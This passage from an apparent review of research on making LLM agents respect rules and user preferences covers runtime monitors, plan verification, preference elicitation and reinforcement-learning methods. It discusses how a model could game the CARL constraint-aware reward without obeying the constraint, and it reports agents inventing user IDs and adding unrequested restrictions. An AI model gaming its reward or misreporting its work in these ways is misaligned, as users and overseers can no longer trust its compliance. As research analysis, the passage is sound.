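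During the task, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, even if the plan passed only some of the checks. The agent can then look for another way forward in the remaining steps of the plan. The advance check also covers obligations that a monitor can't enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it.

He and colleagues compared SOTERIA with three systems that check actions but provide no plan. They used the airline and retail tasks from τ²-Bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, the Tool Decathlon test mentioned earlier. The last three columns count only tasks completed without a violation:

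| | No checks: completed | No checks: no violation | Best system with checks only | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.3% | 35.1% |
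| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 11.6% |

For both models in this table, checks without a plan lowered success on the retail tasks, while SOTERIA raised it considerably. On Toolathlon, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA (18.6%) than when it was free to break rules (30.2%). A plan that passes the checks may also end in a refusal, so verification doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

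It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the plan. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, a plan with no verification or monitor gave 44% success. Verifying the plan raised this to 46%, the ready-made procedures to 50%, and the monitor to 60%. No version had the same monitor without a plan, so the improvement may have come from the monitor having better rules than the other systems. SOTERIA writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80.

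### Who writes the rules

For SOTERIA, He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules from the policy documents, then checked them and wrote the missing ones. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 rules for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. They also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results, so they report perfect compliance with rules they had already revised on the same tasks. A company that deploys such an agent should expect to find mistakes in its first set of rules.

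Handwritten rules can be badly wrong, and a wrong rule reliably blocks good actions. Reddy and colleagues checked each blocked call against the correct solution to the task. Their rule about canceling reservations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but their rule about baggage was right only 2 times out of 42.

Language models can write usable rules in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text, and Qwen3-8B had the same success rate with these as with the handwritten rules, even though the generated rules included some unnecessary checks. But that was a single test on a clearly written policy. Dantas and colleagues cite a harder test, in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Its output had valid syntax 96.1% of the time but the correct meaning only 24.8% of the time.

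A few hours of work is reasonable for an airline policy that covers every customer, but much less practical for one person's dislikes. A model would have to turn those dislikes into rules during the conversation, probably with nobody to check them.

### Facts the software cannot observe

Software checks can enforce a rule only if the software can read the facts the rule depends on. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information, including the time of booking, to try to get a forbidden cancellation. In tests with gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, agents with Reddy and colleagues' checks handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The checks worked because the real details were in the database. They could not have used the database to catch a lie about why the customer wanted to cancel.

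The refund rule has a similar weakness. It checks that someone gave the email address of the order's owner, but that person may not be the owner. The agents in Sah and colleagues' study sometimes skipped the lookup and invented a user ID. A formal rule can catch that by requiring the ID to come from an earlier tool result, as SOTERIA does for refund amounts. Agent-C also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while it works, but a real airline might sell the last seat between the check and the booking.

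Approval is harder to verify, because it happens in conversation. Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the user's approval in the history of calls so that rules can check for it. For the wrinkled suit, a rule could require this call before the agent switches on the steamer. But if the model mistakes a vague reply for consent and makes the call, the rule will let the agent switch on the steamer anyway. A button that only the user can press would be better evidence of consent.

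## When should an agent ask the user, and what should it ask?

An agent can check the cupboards to see whether a house has an iron, but it can learn that the user dislikes heat only from the user, who may not think to mention it. *Preference elicitation* means finding out what a user wants by asking questions or observing choices. One good question can prevent several rejected plans, but each question takes the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything leaves the user doing most of the planning.

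### Constraints that form during planning

Some user constraints don't exist until the user sees an option. For example, a traveler may have no opinion about hotel noise until the agent proposes a room above a nightclub. World constraints, such as a flight being sold out, exist whether or not anyone checks.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travelers and nine travel agents. They found that people formed preferences as they explored what was available, and changed them as they weighed one wish against another. The travelers also used two AI tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor, for about half an hour each to plan a trip they had in mind. The tools often produced an itinerary too quickly, and the plans were generic. The tools responded to stated needs but rarely asked about ambiguities or conflicts. The travel agents probed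 for their clients' preferences and helped them negotiate conflicting wishes.

The travelers tried these tools in summer 2024, so current tools may ask more. The findings about people are probably less dated. These findings suggest that an agent can't collect every constraint with a questionnaire at the start. It can ask about dates and budget right away, but it may have to show the user a draft, or two contrasting options, before the user can say what matters. The agents tested on AdaPlanBench had more trouble with user constraints than with world constraints, even though the simulated users' dislikes were fixed from the start.

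### What is a question worth?

An agent should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose it is booking dinner for a user who, by its estimate, has a 30% chance of being vegetarian. A steakhouse is worth 10 to a meat-eater and 0 to a vegetarian, while a pasta restaurant is worth 6 to either.

If the agent acts now, plan A has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so it chooses plan A over plan B. If it asks first, it can choose plan A for a meat-eater and plan B for a vegetarian, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The agent should ask if this gain of 1.8 outweighs the user's time and annoyance.

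More generally, let U(a, θ) be the value of plan a to a user with preferences θ. Learning θ is worth

E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)],

where "max" means choosing the best plan and E is the average over the preferences the user might have. In the first term the agent learns the preferences and then chooses. In the second it has to choose first.

The value of the dinner question depends on how likely the user is to be vegetarian:

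| Chance of a vegetarian | Value of acting now | Value of asking first | Worth of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 (plan A) | 9.8 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 7 (plan A) | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 6 (either plan) | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 6 (plan B) | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The question is most useful when the two plans look equally good. It would not help if no answer could change the plan, for example if the best restaurant in town served excellent food of both kinds.

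The value of asking also depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose plan A could trigger an allergy, making it worth −50 to three users in ten. Without asking, the agent would choose plan B, and the question would be worth 2.8. If the only alternative to plan A were to book nothing, worth 0, the question would be worth 7. Asking is therefore especially valuable before a harmful or irreversible action when the agent has no good fallback.

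Unreliable answers reduce the value of asking. If the user misunderstands the original dinner question one time in ten, asking first yields about 8.3, and the question is worth 1.3 instead of 1.8.

A real agent has none of these numbers, so it has to estimate what the user might want, how well each plan would suit them, and how much they mind being interrupted. (The same estimates could also be used to set the penalties that PDDL3 attaches to soft preferences.) Most methods for asking questions replace some of these quantities with something easier to measure.

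### Noticing a gap in the request

The easiest case is a request with an obvious gap. In *Ask-before-Plan*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) rewrote TravelPlanner requests so that most had one to three faults. Some lacked a detail, such as the budget or the departure date. Others included a detail the database could not satisfy, such as a type of room with no matching listing. An agent can spot a missing budget by reading the request, but it has to search the database to discover that a room type is unavailable.

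The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 example conversations to decide at each turn whether anything still needed clarifying. Given correct search results, it made the right decision 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.0% for GPT-3.5 with only a prompt. With search results from the system's own tool calls, its accuracy was still 97.3%.

When GPT-3.5 then wrote the plans, clarification raised the share of user requirements they met from 8.4% to 19.2%, but only one plan in 1,000 satisfied every constraint. Knowing what to ask was of limited use when the planner could not use the answers. The decision to ask was also unusually simple because every fault came from a fixed list of 11 kinds and needed fixing, so the agent never had to judge whether a detail was worth the user's time.

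### Choosing between possible preferences

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to put groceries in a fridge after seeing the user do it twice. Two demonstrations are consistent with many rules. If the apples went on the top shelf both times, the user may want all fruit there or only apples.

APRICOT has GPT-4 write five candidate preferences that fit the demonstrations, and initially treats them as equally likely. It makes a plan for each candidate, and a language model scores every plan against every candidate. The score, R, is the share of items that the plan places according to that preference. Another prompt produces 20 yes-or-no questions, two for each pair of candidates.

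The software then picks the question with the greatest *information gain*, which is the expected drop in the entropy of the probabilities. Five equally likely candidates have an entropy of 2.32 bits. Suppose two candidates imply "yes" to a question and three imply "no". The answer will leave an average of 1.35 bits, a gain of 0.97. A question that separates one candidate from the other four gains only 0.72. After each answer, APRICOT updates the probabilities and decides whether to continue. It stops when some plan ξ satisfies

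Σᵢ P(θᵢ) [max R(ξ′, θᵢ) − R(ξ, θᵢ)] ≤ 0.07.

The bracket is how far plan ξ falls short of the best available plan if the user's preference is θᵢ. In the dinner example, plan A falls short by 6 for a vegetarian and by 0 for a meat-eater, so its expected shortfall is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. This equals the value of the question, because the smallest expected shortfall among the available plans is always the value of learning the user's preferences. The threshold of 0.07 therefore sets how much a further question must be worth for the agent to ask it. Wang and colleagues arrive at the threshold differently, by assuming that a wrong plan falls short by at least 0.35 under the correct candidate, which starts with a probability of one fifth.

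Information gain is a less direct measure of a question's value, because a question can separate two candidates very well even if both lead to the same plan.

Wang and colleagues tested APRICOT on 100 simulated fridge tasks, with a language model playing the user:

| | Correct preference found | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 35% | 0 |
| Language model decides what to ask | 39% | about 7.7 |
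| Same, but with the candidate preferences | 43% | about 4.0 |
| APRICOT | 58% | 2.15 |

Using explicit probabilities produced better results with fewer questions. However, lowering the stopping threshold made APRICOT ask more questions and reduced its accuracy on the most complex kinds of preference. The simulated user sometimes answered wrongly, and each wrong answer shifted the probabilities towards the wrong candidate.

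Of the 42 failures, 9 came from those answers and 8 from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. In another 11, none of the five candidates matched the user's real preference. More questions would not have helped in these cases, because APRICOT can only choose among its candidates.

### How much do agents find out by asking?

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents ask without special training. GPT-4o plays a user who wants help with parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel, and has several preferences about each. The user reveals preferences only through hints, and only when the agent asks about something relevant or has made no progress for several turns. For instance, a user who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The agent has up to 20 turns to search and ask before choosing from a list in which most options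 are wrong.

The best option scores 1, an acceptable but more expensive one scores 0.8, and any other scores 0. In one version, the agent names a single option for each part of the trip. In the other, it can name several, and only the best one counts.

| | One option: score | One option: preferences found by asking | Several options: score | Several options: preferences found by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
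| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 24% | 0.71 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 24% | 0.67 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 26% | 0.61 | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 13% | 0.37 | 17% |

When GPT-4o could name several options, its score more than doubled, although it learned about half as many preferences. The score rose because the extra options covered more possibilities, which is of little use to someone who has to book one hotel. When limited to one option, Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences but had only the third-highest score, so it did not always use what it learned well.

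Allowing more turns didn't reliably help, because the extra conversation was often repetitive or off topic. Qian and colleagues found that agents usually erred by guessing too early and rarely asked too much.

UserBench may understate what these agents would learn from people. It treats a vague question as a failed attempt, but people would often say something useful if asked "What sort of hotel do you like?" It also tested models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

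### Training agents to ask

Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, train a model to ask questions by rewarding conversations for what they reveal. GPT-4 sees a description of the user and writes an ideal response to a request. The model in training doesn't see the description, and has to question a simulated user. Each conversation then receives the score

log p(ideal response | request, conversation),

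where p comes from the model before training. If the user asks for a book and the conversation reveals a love of scientifically rigorous science fiction, the ideal list of books becomes more predictable and the score rises.

In TO-GATE, the model holds ten conversations for each request. Training makes the questions in the best conversation more likely and those in the worst less likely. An earlier method, STaR-GATE, learned only from the best conversations, so it did not discourage irrelevant questions. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred TO-GATE's final responses to the untrained model's 83% of the time, compared with 74% for STaR-GATE. The requests were general ones to an assistant, not planning tasks. The score also does not penalize asking questions, although each conversation had at most three rounds.

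The UserBench team then trained agents to use their turns more efficiently. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments that require conversation with a user, including one based on UserBench's trips. An agent earns a reward rₜ whenever it makes progress on turn t, and the whole conversation scores

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ,

where γ is at most 1. If γ were 0.8, a correct choice worth 1 would earn 0.64 on the third turn but only 0.21 on the eighth. Every question delays the reward, so it has a cost, but a question that leads to the right choice still pays off.

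Asking a question often earns no immediate reward because the benefit comes later, for example when the agent chooses the right hotel. Training collapsed when each turn received credit only for its own immediate reward. Giving every turn in a conversation the same credit worked best on average.

On the travel tasks, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.573 and GPT-4o scored 0.364. When trained without the discount for later turns, Qwen3-8B still scored 0.505, so most of its advantage over GPT-4o did not depend on the discount. Size mattered much less than training, since the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.172 and a trained model one eighth as large scored 0.509. *EAU* (2026) tests a newer training method in the same environments and describes the agent's problem as a repeated choice between asking the user and committing to an action.

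Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, set an explicit price for each question. (This is a different team from the one that interviewed travelers.) Their agent receives a vague version of a coding or research request, while a simulated user has the precise version. The price depends on how much effort the answer requires:

- If the precise request contains the answers to all the agent's questions, the agent gains a bonus of 0.05.
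- If the user has to think about a question and then can't answer it, the agent loses 0.1.
- If the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting the code, the agent loses 0.5.

A question that makes the user do extra work is worth asking only if it raises the main task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. The agent also gains or loses reward depending on whether it follows the user's communication preferences, such as a preference for getting all the questions at the start.

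The table shows scores out of 100 for a task in which the agent has to find the parts of a program that need changing:

| | Task | Low effort for the user | Communication preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained only on the task | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained without the price on questions | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
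| Trained with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training only on the task made the agent much better at coding but worse at following the user's preferences. With all three rewards, it also learned when to ask. It went from asking questions on 50% of vague coding requests to 100%, and it still rarely asked when the request was precise. But these preferences concern how the agent communicates, so the results don't show whether it would ask about a diet or a budget.

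### Knowing the preference but missing the best plan

Even a perfect answer from the user doesn't ensure a good plan. In *COMPASS*, Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on planning trips to American national parks. A simulated user gradually disclosed hard constraints and a clear objective, such as the lowest price or the most desired features from a list. The researchers enumerated every feasible combination of hotels, flights and permits to measure how close each recommendation came to the best one.

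Agents met all the hard constraints about 20 percentage points more often than they found a plan in the top 10% of feasible ones. They tended to stop at the first plan that worked. On trips where GPT-5 found a feasible plan, it found one in the top 5% more than 80% of the time if a single search was enough to find the best plan, and about 60% of the time if that took more than five searches.

In one case, the user wanted the cheapest trip from New York to Yellowstone on any dates in August. Claude Sonnet 4 searched only two sets of dates, and its hotel and flight dates did not match. GPT-5 sampled dates across the month, but it also required free cancellation, which the user had not requested and which could have excluded cheaper options. Asking the user more questions about preferences would not have fixed either agent's search.

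In other cases, the agent can't do what the user wants. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu et al., 2026) introduced TravelBench, which draws on real travel queries and separately tests agents on tasks they can solve without help, tasks that require uncovering implicit preferences through conversation, and tasks beyond what their tools can do. Even advanced models performed unevenly across the three. When a task is beyond its tools, the agent should explain what it can't do, because asking for more detail only wastes the user's time.

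### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users make these experiments affordable, but they also introduce errors. Human annotators read 198 replies from COMPASS's simulated user, played by GPT-5, and found that it invented a fact in 6.1% of them and failed to disclose information as instructed in 4.0%. If inventions are independent across replies, a conversation with four replies has about a 22% chance of containing at least one invented fact. An agent can then lose points for respecting a constraint that the simulated user made up.

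Simulated users are also more patient and consistent than people. They answer until the conversation ends and usually keep their original goals. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that real users change their goals partway through and ask for clarification themselves.

People can also be more helpful than a simulated user. In two of UserRL's guessing games, the trained agents scored higher with human partners than with GPT-4o simulating the user. In one of these games, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 with people and 0.56 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o usually gave short answers such as "yes" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and added hints. Someone booking a trip may be less forthcoming than someone playing a game.

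In the best test with real people, Sun and colleagues had 33 participants with programming experience work on 100 coding tasks with each of three agents. The trained agent averaged an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained agent 71%, so the trained agent's questions may have partly made up for its weaker coding.

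The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79% of cases. But some complained that its questions were excessive or generic, or that it kept asking when they had no details to give. It also asked more questions that took effort to answer than the other agents, even though training had penalized these heavily. The simulated user apparently did not accurately predict how much work a question would be for a person.

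### Wrong guesses and forgotten answers

An agent that asks less has to infer more, and a wrong inference can be hard for the user to notice. If GPT-5's free-cancellation requirement did exclude cheaper options, the user might never have learned of them. GPT-5 did explain some of its other assumptions, such as that midweek travel would be cheaper. A stated assumption works like a question that the user only has to answer if the assumption is wrong. Stating an assumption is less suitable for a possible allergy, since the user might not read the explanation.

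The agent also has to keep following the user's answer for the rest of the conversation. PrefEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether models keep following a user's preferences over many turns. Models probably differ a lot in this, as they did in how often they repeated known violations in AdaPlanBench. In Ask-before-Plan, clarification improved most results but reduced the share of plans that respected minimum hotel stays from about 30% to about 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the longer conversation distracted the planner.

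Training can also make an agent neglect preferences. When Sun and colleagues left out the reward for following preferences, compliance with one of them, a requested output format, fell from almost 100% to about 30% as training continued.

An agent can add each of the user's answers to the list of constraints that a verifier checks, and mark whether the user stated each constraint or the agent inferred it. If a constraint later rules out every plan, the agent can recheck the ones it inferred before asking the user to give something up.

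## Can respect for constraints be trained into the model?

Most of the methods so far add something around the model, such as a verifier, a solver or a record of the world. Training changes the model itself. Earlier sections covered training a model to predict what its actions will do and to ask useful questions. Developers can also train it on plans that worked, or reward it for plans that meet the constraints. The agent then needs no verifier while it serves a user, but training only makes violations less likely, whereas a solver or a runtime rule can exclude them.

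### Training a separate planner

Some developers train one model to write plans and leave another, the executor, to carry them out. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use websites. Given the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the contributors page, then find and follow the top contributor. The executor turns each step into clicks and typing.

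Good plans to train on were hard to find, because a model that sees only the request often writes a plan that doesn't match how the website works. Erdogan and colleagues therefore had an agent attempt the tasks, kept the runs that a scoring model judged successful, and had GPT-4o infer a plan from each one. GPT-4o then wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans that imitated these, and another 5,000 based on the kinds of task the planner had failed. Writing the extra plans took under an hour because no agent had to carry them out.

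The table shows the share of 165 web tasks completed. Both models are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and each row adds to the one above:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on the benchmark's own examples | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Plans from new successful runs | 24.2% | 30.3% |
| 10,000 imitation plans | 27.1% | 39.4% |
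| 5,000 plans aimed at failures | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| A new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

The trained executor did much worse with an untrained planner than with no planner, probably because it followed steps that the websites didn't support. Plans taken from successful runs contain only steps that the website allowed, so a model trained on them may learn world constraints indirectly. Having both models reason before answering raised the best score to 57.6%, but replanning after every action is slow. The scores count completed tasks, so they don't show how many constraints the agent broke.

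A trained planner can also help executors it never worked with in training. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLET, a planner for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the first training plans from correct solutions. Two executors, a basic Llama-3.1-8B and a version already trained on such tasks, then tried each task with and without the plan. The researchers discarded any plan that made either executor do worse.

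After learning from the remaining plans, the planner practiced writing its own. A plan earned a reward from each executor that scored higher with it than without it. The reward was

(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where n is the number of actions the executor took without the plan, m is the number it took with the plan, and α was 0.2. If an executor failed after 12 actions on its own and succeeded in 10 with the plan, the plan earned 1.2² = 1.44. A plan that didn't raise the executor's score earned nothing, even if it saved time.

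EAGLET raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across the three benchmarks from 39.5 to 59.4 out of 100, GPT-4.1's from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. Stronger executors gained fewer points, but they also had less room to improve. EAGLET closed about 33% of Llama's gap to a perfect score, 27% of GPT-4.1's and 23% of GPT-5's. On WebShop, the only one of the three benchmarks with user requirements, GPT-5's score rose from 75.3 to 80.1.

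### Partial credit for each constraint

Neither planner's reward explicitly includes constraints. A more direct method is to train one model to do the whole task and reward it for each constraint its plan satisfies.

The experiments in the rest of this section mostly use an algorithm called GRPO. For each request, the model writes a group of plans, usually eight, and a program scores them. A plan with score r gets the value

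(r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes plans with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If training rewards only complete success and all eight plans fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from them.

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this on TravelPlanner by giving partial credit. A plan in the right format scored the fractions of commonsense rules and user requirements it met, added together. It earned an extra point for meeting all the rules, another for meeting all the requirements, and a third for meeting everything. A plan that met seven of eight rules and both requirements would score 0.875 + 1 + 1 = 2.875 out of 5.

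When it had to look up the information itself, Qwen3-8B completed none of these tasks before training. After 500 training steps with rewards for partial success, it completed 39.9%, averaged over five runs. When only complete success was rewarded, all five runs ended at 0%. The larger Qwen3-32B reached 42.3% with partial credit and 44.3% without it, so it could learn from the rarer reward for complete success. After longer training, Qwen3-8B reached 56.4% and Qwen3-32B reached 56.9%. GPT-5, with no special training, reached 21.2%.

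In March 2026, Wu, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score 62.8% on the same test, using about 1,000 artificial requests (*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*). A 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% when trained on requests of mixed difficulty, but only 25.9% when every request had many constraints, because it so rarely succeeded on them during training. The best model met all of the user's requirements in only 66.5% of its plans, compared with 87.4% for the commonsense rules.

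### Rewarding sensitivity to constraints

Partial credit requires a program that can check each constraint separately. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, instead reward the model for changing its answer when constraints appear in the prompt. They argue that models often fail because they neglect constraints, even when they can reason well. Their reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = R_task(x, y) + α R_CA(x, y).

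The task reward R_task is 1 if the plan passes the benchmark's test and 0 if it fails. The constraint-aware reward R_CA compares two probability distributions:

R_CA = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π(y | x∖C)], summing over all responses y.

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to the full prompt x, and x∖C is the same prompt with the constraints deleted. This sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if deleting the constraints doesn't change the probabilities of the model's responses. The weight α was 0.001. A separate penalty discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting version.

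The model can't list every possible response, so the software uses the plans the model has already written to estimate the divergence. The software computes how likely each plan would have been without the constraints, which adds about 10% to the training time.

In TravelPlanner the constraints are explicit, so the researchers could remove them directly. For T-Eval, a test of tool use, they had GPT-4o rewrite each request to remove its constraints. For example, GPT-4o removed the time limit from "Find a meeting room that is available for the next two hours".

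Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 45 TravelPlanner requests and tested it on 180 others, with all the travel information supplied. For BlocksWorld they used 100 training problems and 500 test problems. "Ordinary reinforcement" uses the task reward alone:

| | BlocksWorld | TravelPlanner: all commonsense rules | TravelPlanner: all user requirements | TravelPlanner: final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
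| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.2% | 7.8% | 27.8% | 2.2% |
| Trained to copy correct plans | 14.2% | 25.0% | 14.4% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement | 73.8% | 74.4% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| CARL | 77.2% | 81.7% | 59.4% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no special training | 98.2% | 22.2% | 41.7% | 12.2% |

Copying correct plans worked badly, perhaps because the examples contained only final answers, with no reasoning, and showed one solution where many were possible.

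Ordinary reinforcement accounts for most of the improvement on TravelPlanner. CARL's extra reward raised the number of fully correct plans from 81 to 101 out of 180, a useful gain, but some of it could be chance because results can vary considerably between training runs. The 3.4-point gain on BlocksWorld is small enough to be chance. But CARL also beat ordinary reinforcement with several other models, so chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern.

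DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly all the BlocksWorld problems but planned only 12.2% of the TravelPlanner trips correctly. Qi and colleagues take this as evidence that it neglects constraints rather than reasons poorly. But the BlocksWorld prompt lists all the rules, while TravelPlanner's commonsense rules are unstated. The trained models could learn those rules from the task reward, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had to guess them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 52 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 on the commonsense rules but only 7 points higher on the user's requirements. Much of the difference in final scores therefore seems to come from learning the benchmark's rules.

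CARL's gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was larger for the user's requirements (10.5 points) than for the commonsense rules (7.3 points). This fits the design, because the software can delete only constraints that are in the prompt, so an unstated constraint, such as a dislike of heat, can't contribute to the extra reward.

### Sensitivity is not obedience

The constraint-aware reward measures how much a constraint changes the model's behavior, but not whether the change is the right one. Suppose the prompt asks for the wrinkles to come out of a suit without heat. With that constraint deleted, the model is equally likely to mist the suit or steam it. With the constraint included, it might do any of the following:

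| Probability of misting | Probability of steaming | Constraint-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.37 |

The second row comes from 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The third row gives the same total, although the model breaks the constraint nine times in ten. Only the task reward distinguishes the two cases. With a weight of 0.001, the extra reward is 0.00037, compared with 1 for a successful plan, so the task reward should usually determine whether the model learns to keep or break the constraint.

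CARL depends on an accurate task reward. When Qi and colleagues reversed a random 20% of the task rewards in BlocksWorld, CARL's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 56.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning fell further, from 73.8% to 50.2%, so CARL's extra signal was still useful when the task reward was unreliable.

CARL's reward also seemed to help a model that was too weak to earn task rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to teach Qwen3-1.7B to plan in BlocksWorld, but CARL gradually succeeded. This may be because reacting more strongly to the constraints, even wrongly, leads the model to try more varied plans. Once one succeeds, the model can start learning from the task reward.

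The model can also increase the divergence in other ways, without obeying the constraint. The same model supplies both distributions, so it could change what it does when there is no constraint. If the model with 90:10 odds under the constraint moved from 50:50 to 10:90 without it, the reward would rise from 0.37 to 1.76, but the model would treat the user who dislikes heat no differently. It could also mention the constraint more often, which would increase the divergence because such text is much more likely when the constraint is in the prompt.

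Mentioning constraints in a plan can help a model meet them. In one example, two people wanted to spend a week in Texas, staying in entire homes and trying four cuisines. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model listed only hotels and restaurants, and its plan failed. After training with CARL, it wrote each home's room type, house rules and minimum stay beside the booking, and each restaurant's cuisines beside the meal. That plan met every constraint the benchmark checks.

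*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) had used the same kind of reward for questions about images, but it hid part of the picture, whereas CARL deletes constraints. Wang, Guo and colleagues warned that a model can exploit the reward because the divergence has no upper limit, and they added penalties to keep training from collapsing. Qi and colleagues relied on the small weight and the penalty for drifting. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 pushed accuracy on BlocksWorld far below that of ordinary reinforcement, and measuring the difference by squared error reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

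Two further experiments give evidence on whether CARL teaches attention to constraints. When the software deleted the goal instead of the constraints, accuracy fell to 70.4%, so the benefit depends on what is deleted. Removing parts of the trained models' prompts showed that CARL's responses depended more on the constraints, but this is weaker evidence because it measures almost the same thing that the reward had encouraged.

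The baseline in these experiments rewards only complete success, so a comparison with partial credit would be more informative. Partial credit indicates which direction is right, so it may work better wherever a program can check each constraint. CARL's approach would be more useful where a program can judge only the final result.

### Does the skill carry over?

A model might learn to read constraints carefully, or it might learn only the particular rules in its training tasks. The second possibility is a serious concern for user constraints, which differ from person to person.

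Qi and colleagues tested the TravelPlanner-trained models on TripCraft, which adds constraints such as public transit schedules and event availability. The share of plans that met all the user's requirements was 14.8% before training, 21.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 25.7% after CARL. Some skill carried over, but the final pass rates were only 0%, 0.2% and 1.1%, respectively. CARL's BlocksWorld training did not help in ALFWorld, where success went from 21.9% to 21.1%, and success in WebShop rose only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

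Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 solved problems from ten formal planning domains. It produced successful plans for 82.9% of new problems from those domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains. Adding reinforcement learning with an exact plan validator didn't help in the unfamiliar domains. Renaming actions and objects greatly reduced the model's success even in the familiar domains, which suggests that it relied heavily on familiar wording. These results may not apply to larger models.

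Transfer was better in Planner-R1. After training on TravelPlanner, the 32B model's score rose from 11.3% to 19.5% on Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks and from 28.0% to 33.9% on Tau-bench's retail tasks. Longer training can undo such gains. After 3,000 steps, the 8B model scored slightly lower on trip planning and calendar scheduling than it had before training, although it continued to improve on retail tasks.

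The reward can also affect how well training transfers to other tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their 7B models on general knowledge questions that required searching Wikipedia. Detailed partial credit lowered the average score from 41.9% to 36.7%, while rewarding only complete categories of constraint raised it to 42.9%. Models trained with the second reward scored about four points lower on TravelPlanner.

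The practice environment may not need to look like the real one. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban improved performance in ScienceWorld more than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Skills transferred better from environments that gave the agent more information to process and required more complex planning. Reasoning step by step during training also helped preserve skills in other domains.

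None of these experiments tests the effect of a new kind of constraint on its own. A direct test would be to train a model on trips with budgets and room types, then test it on trips that add a dietary rule but are otherwise the same.

### Do larger models still need it?

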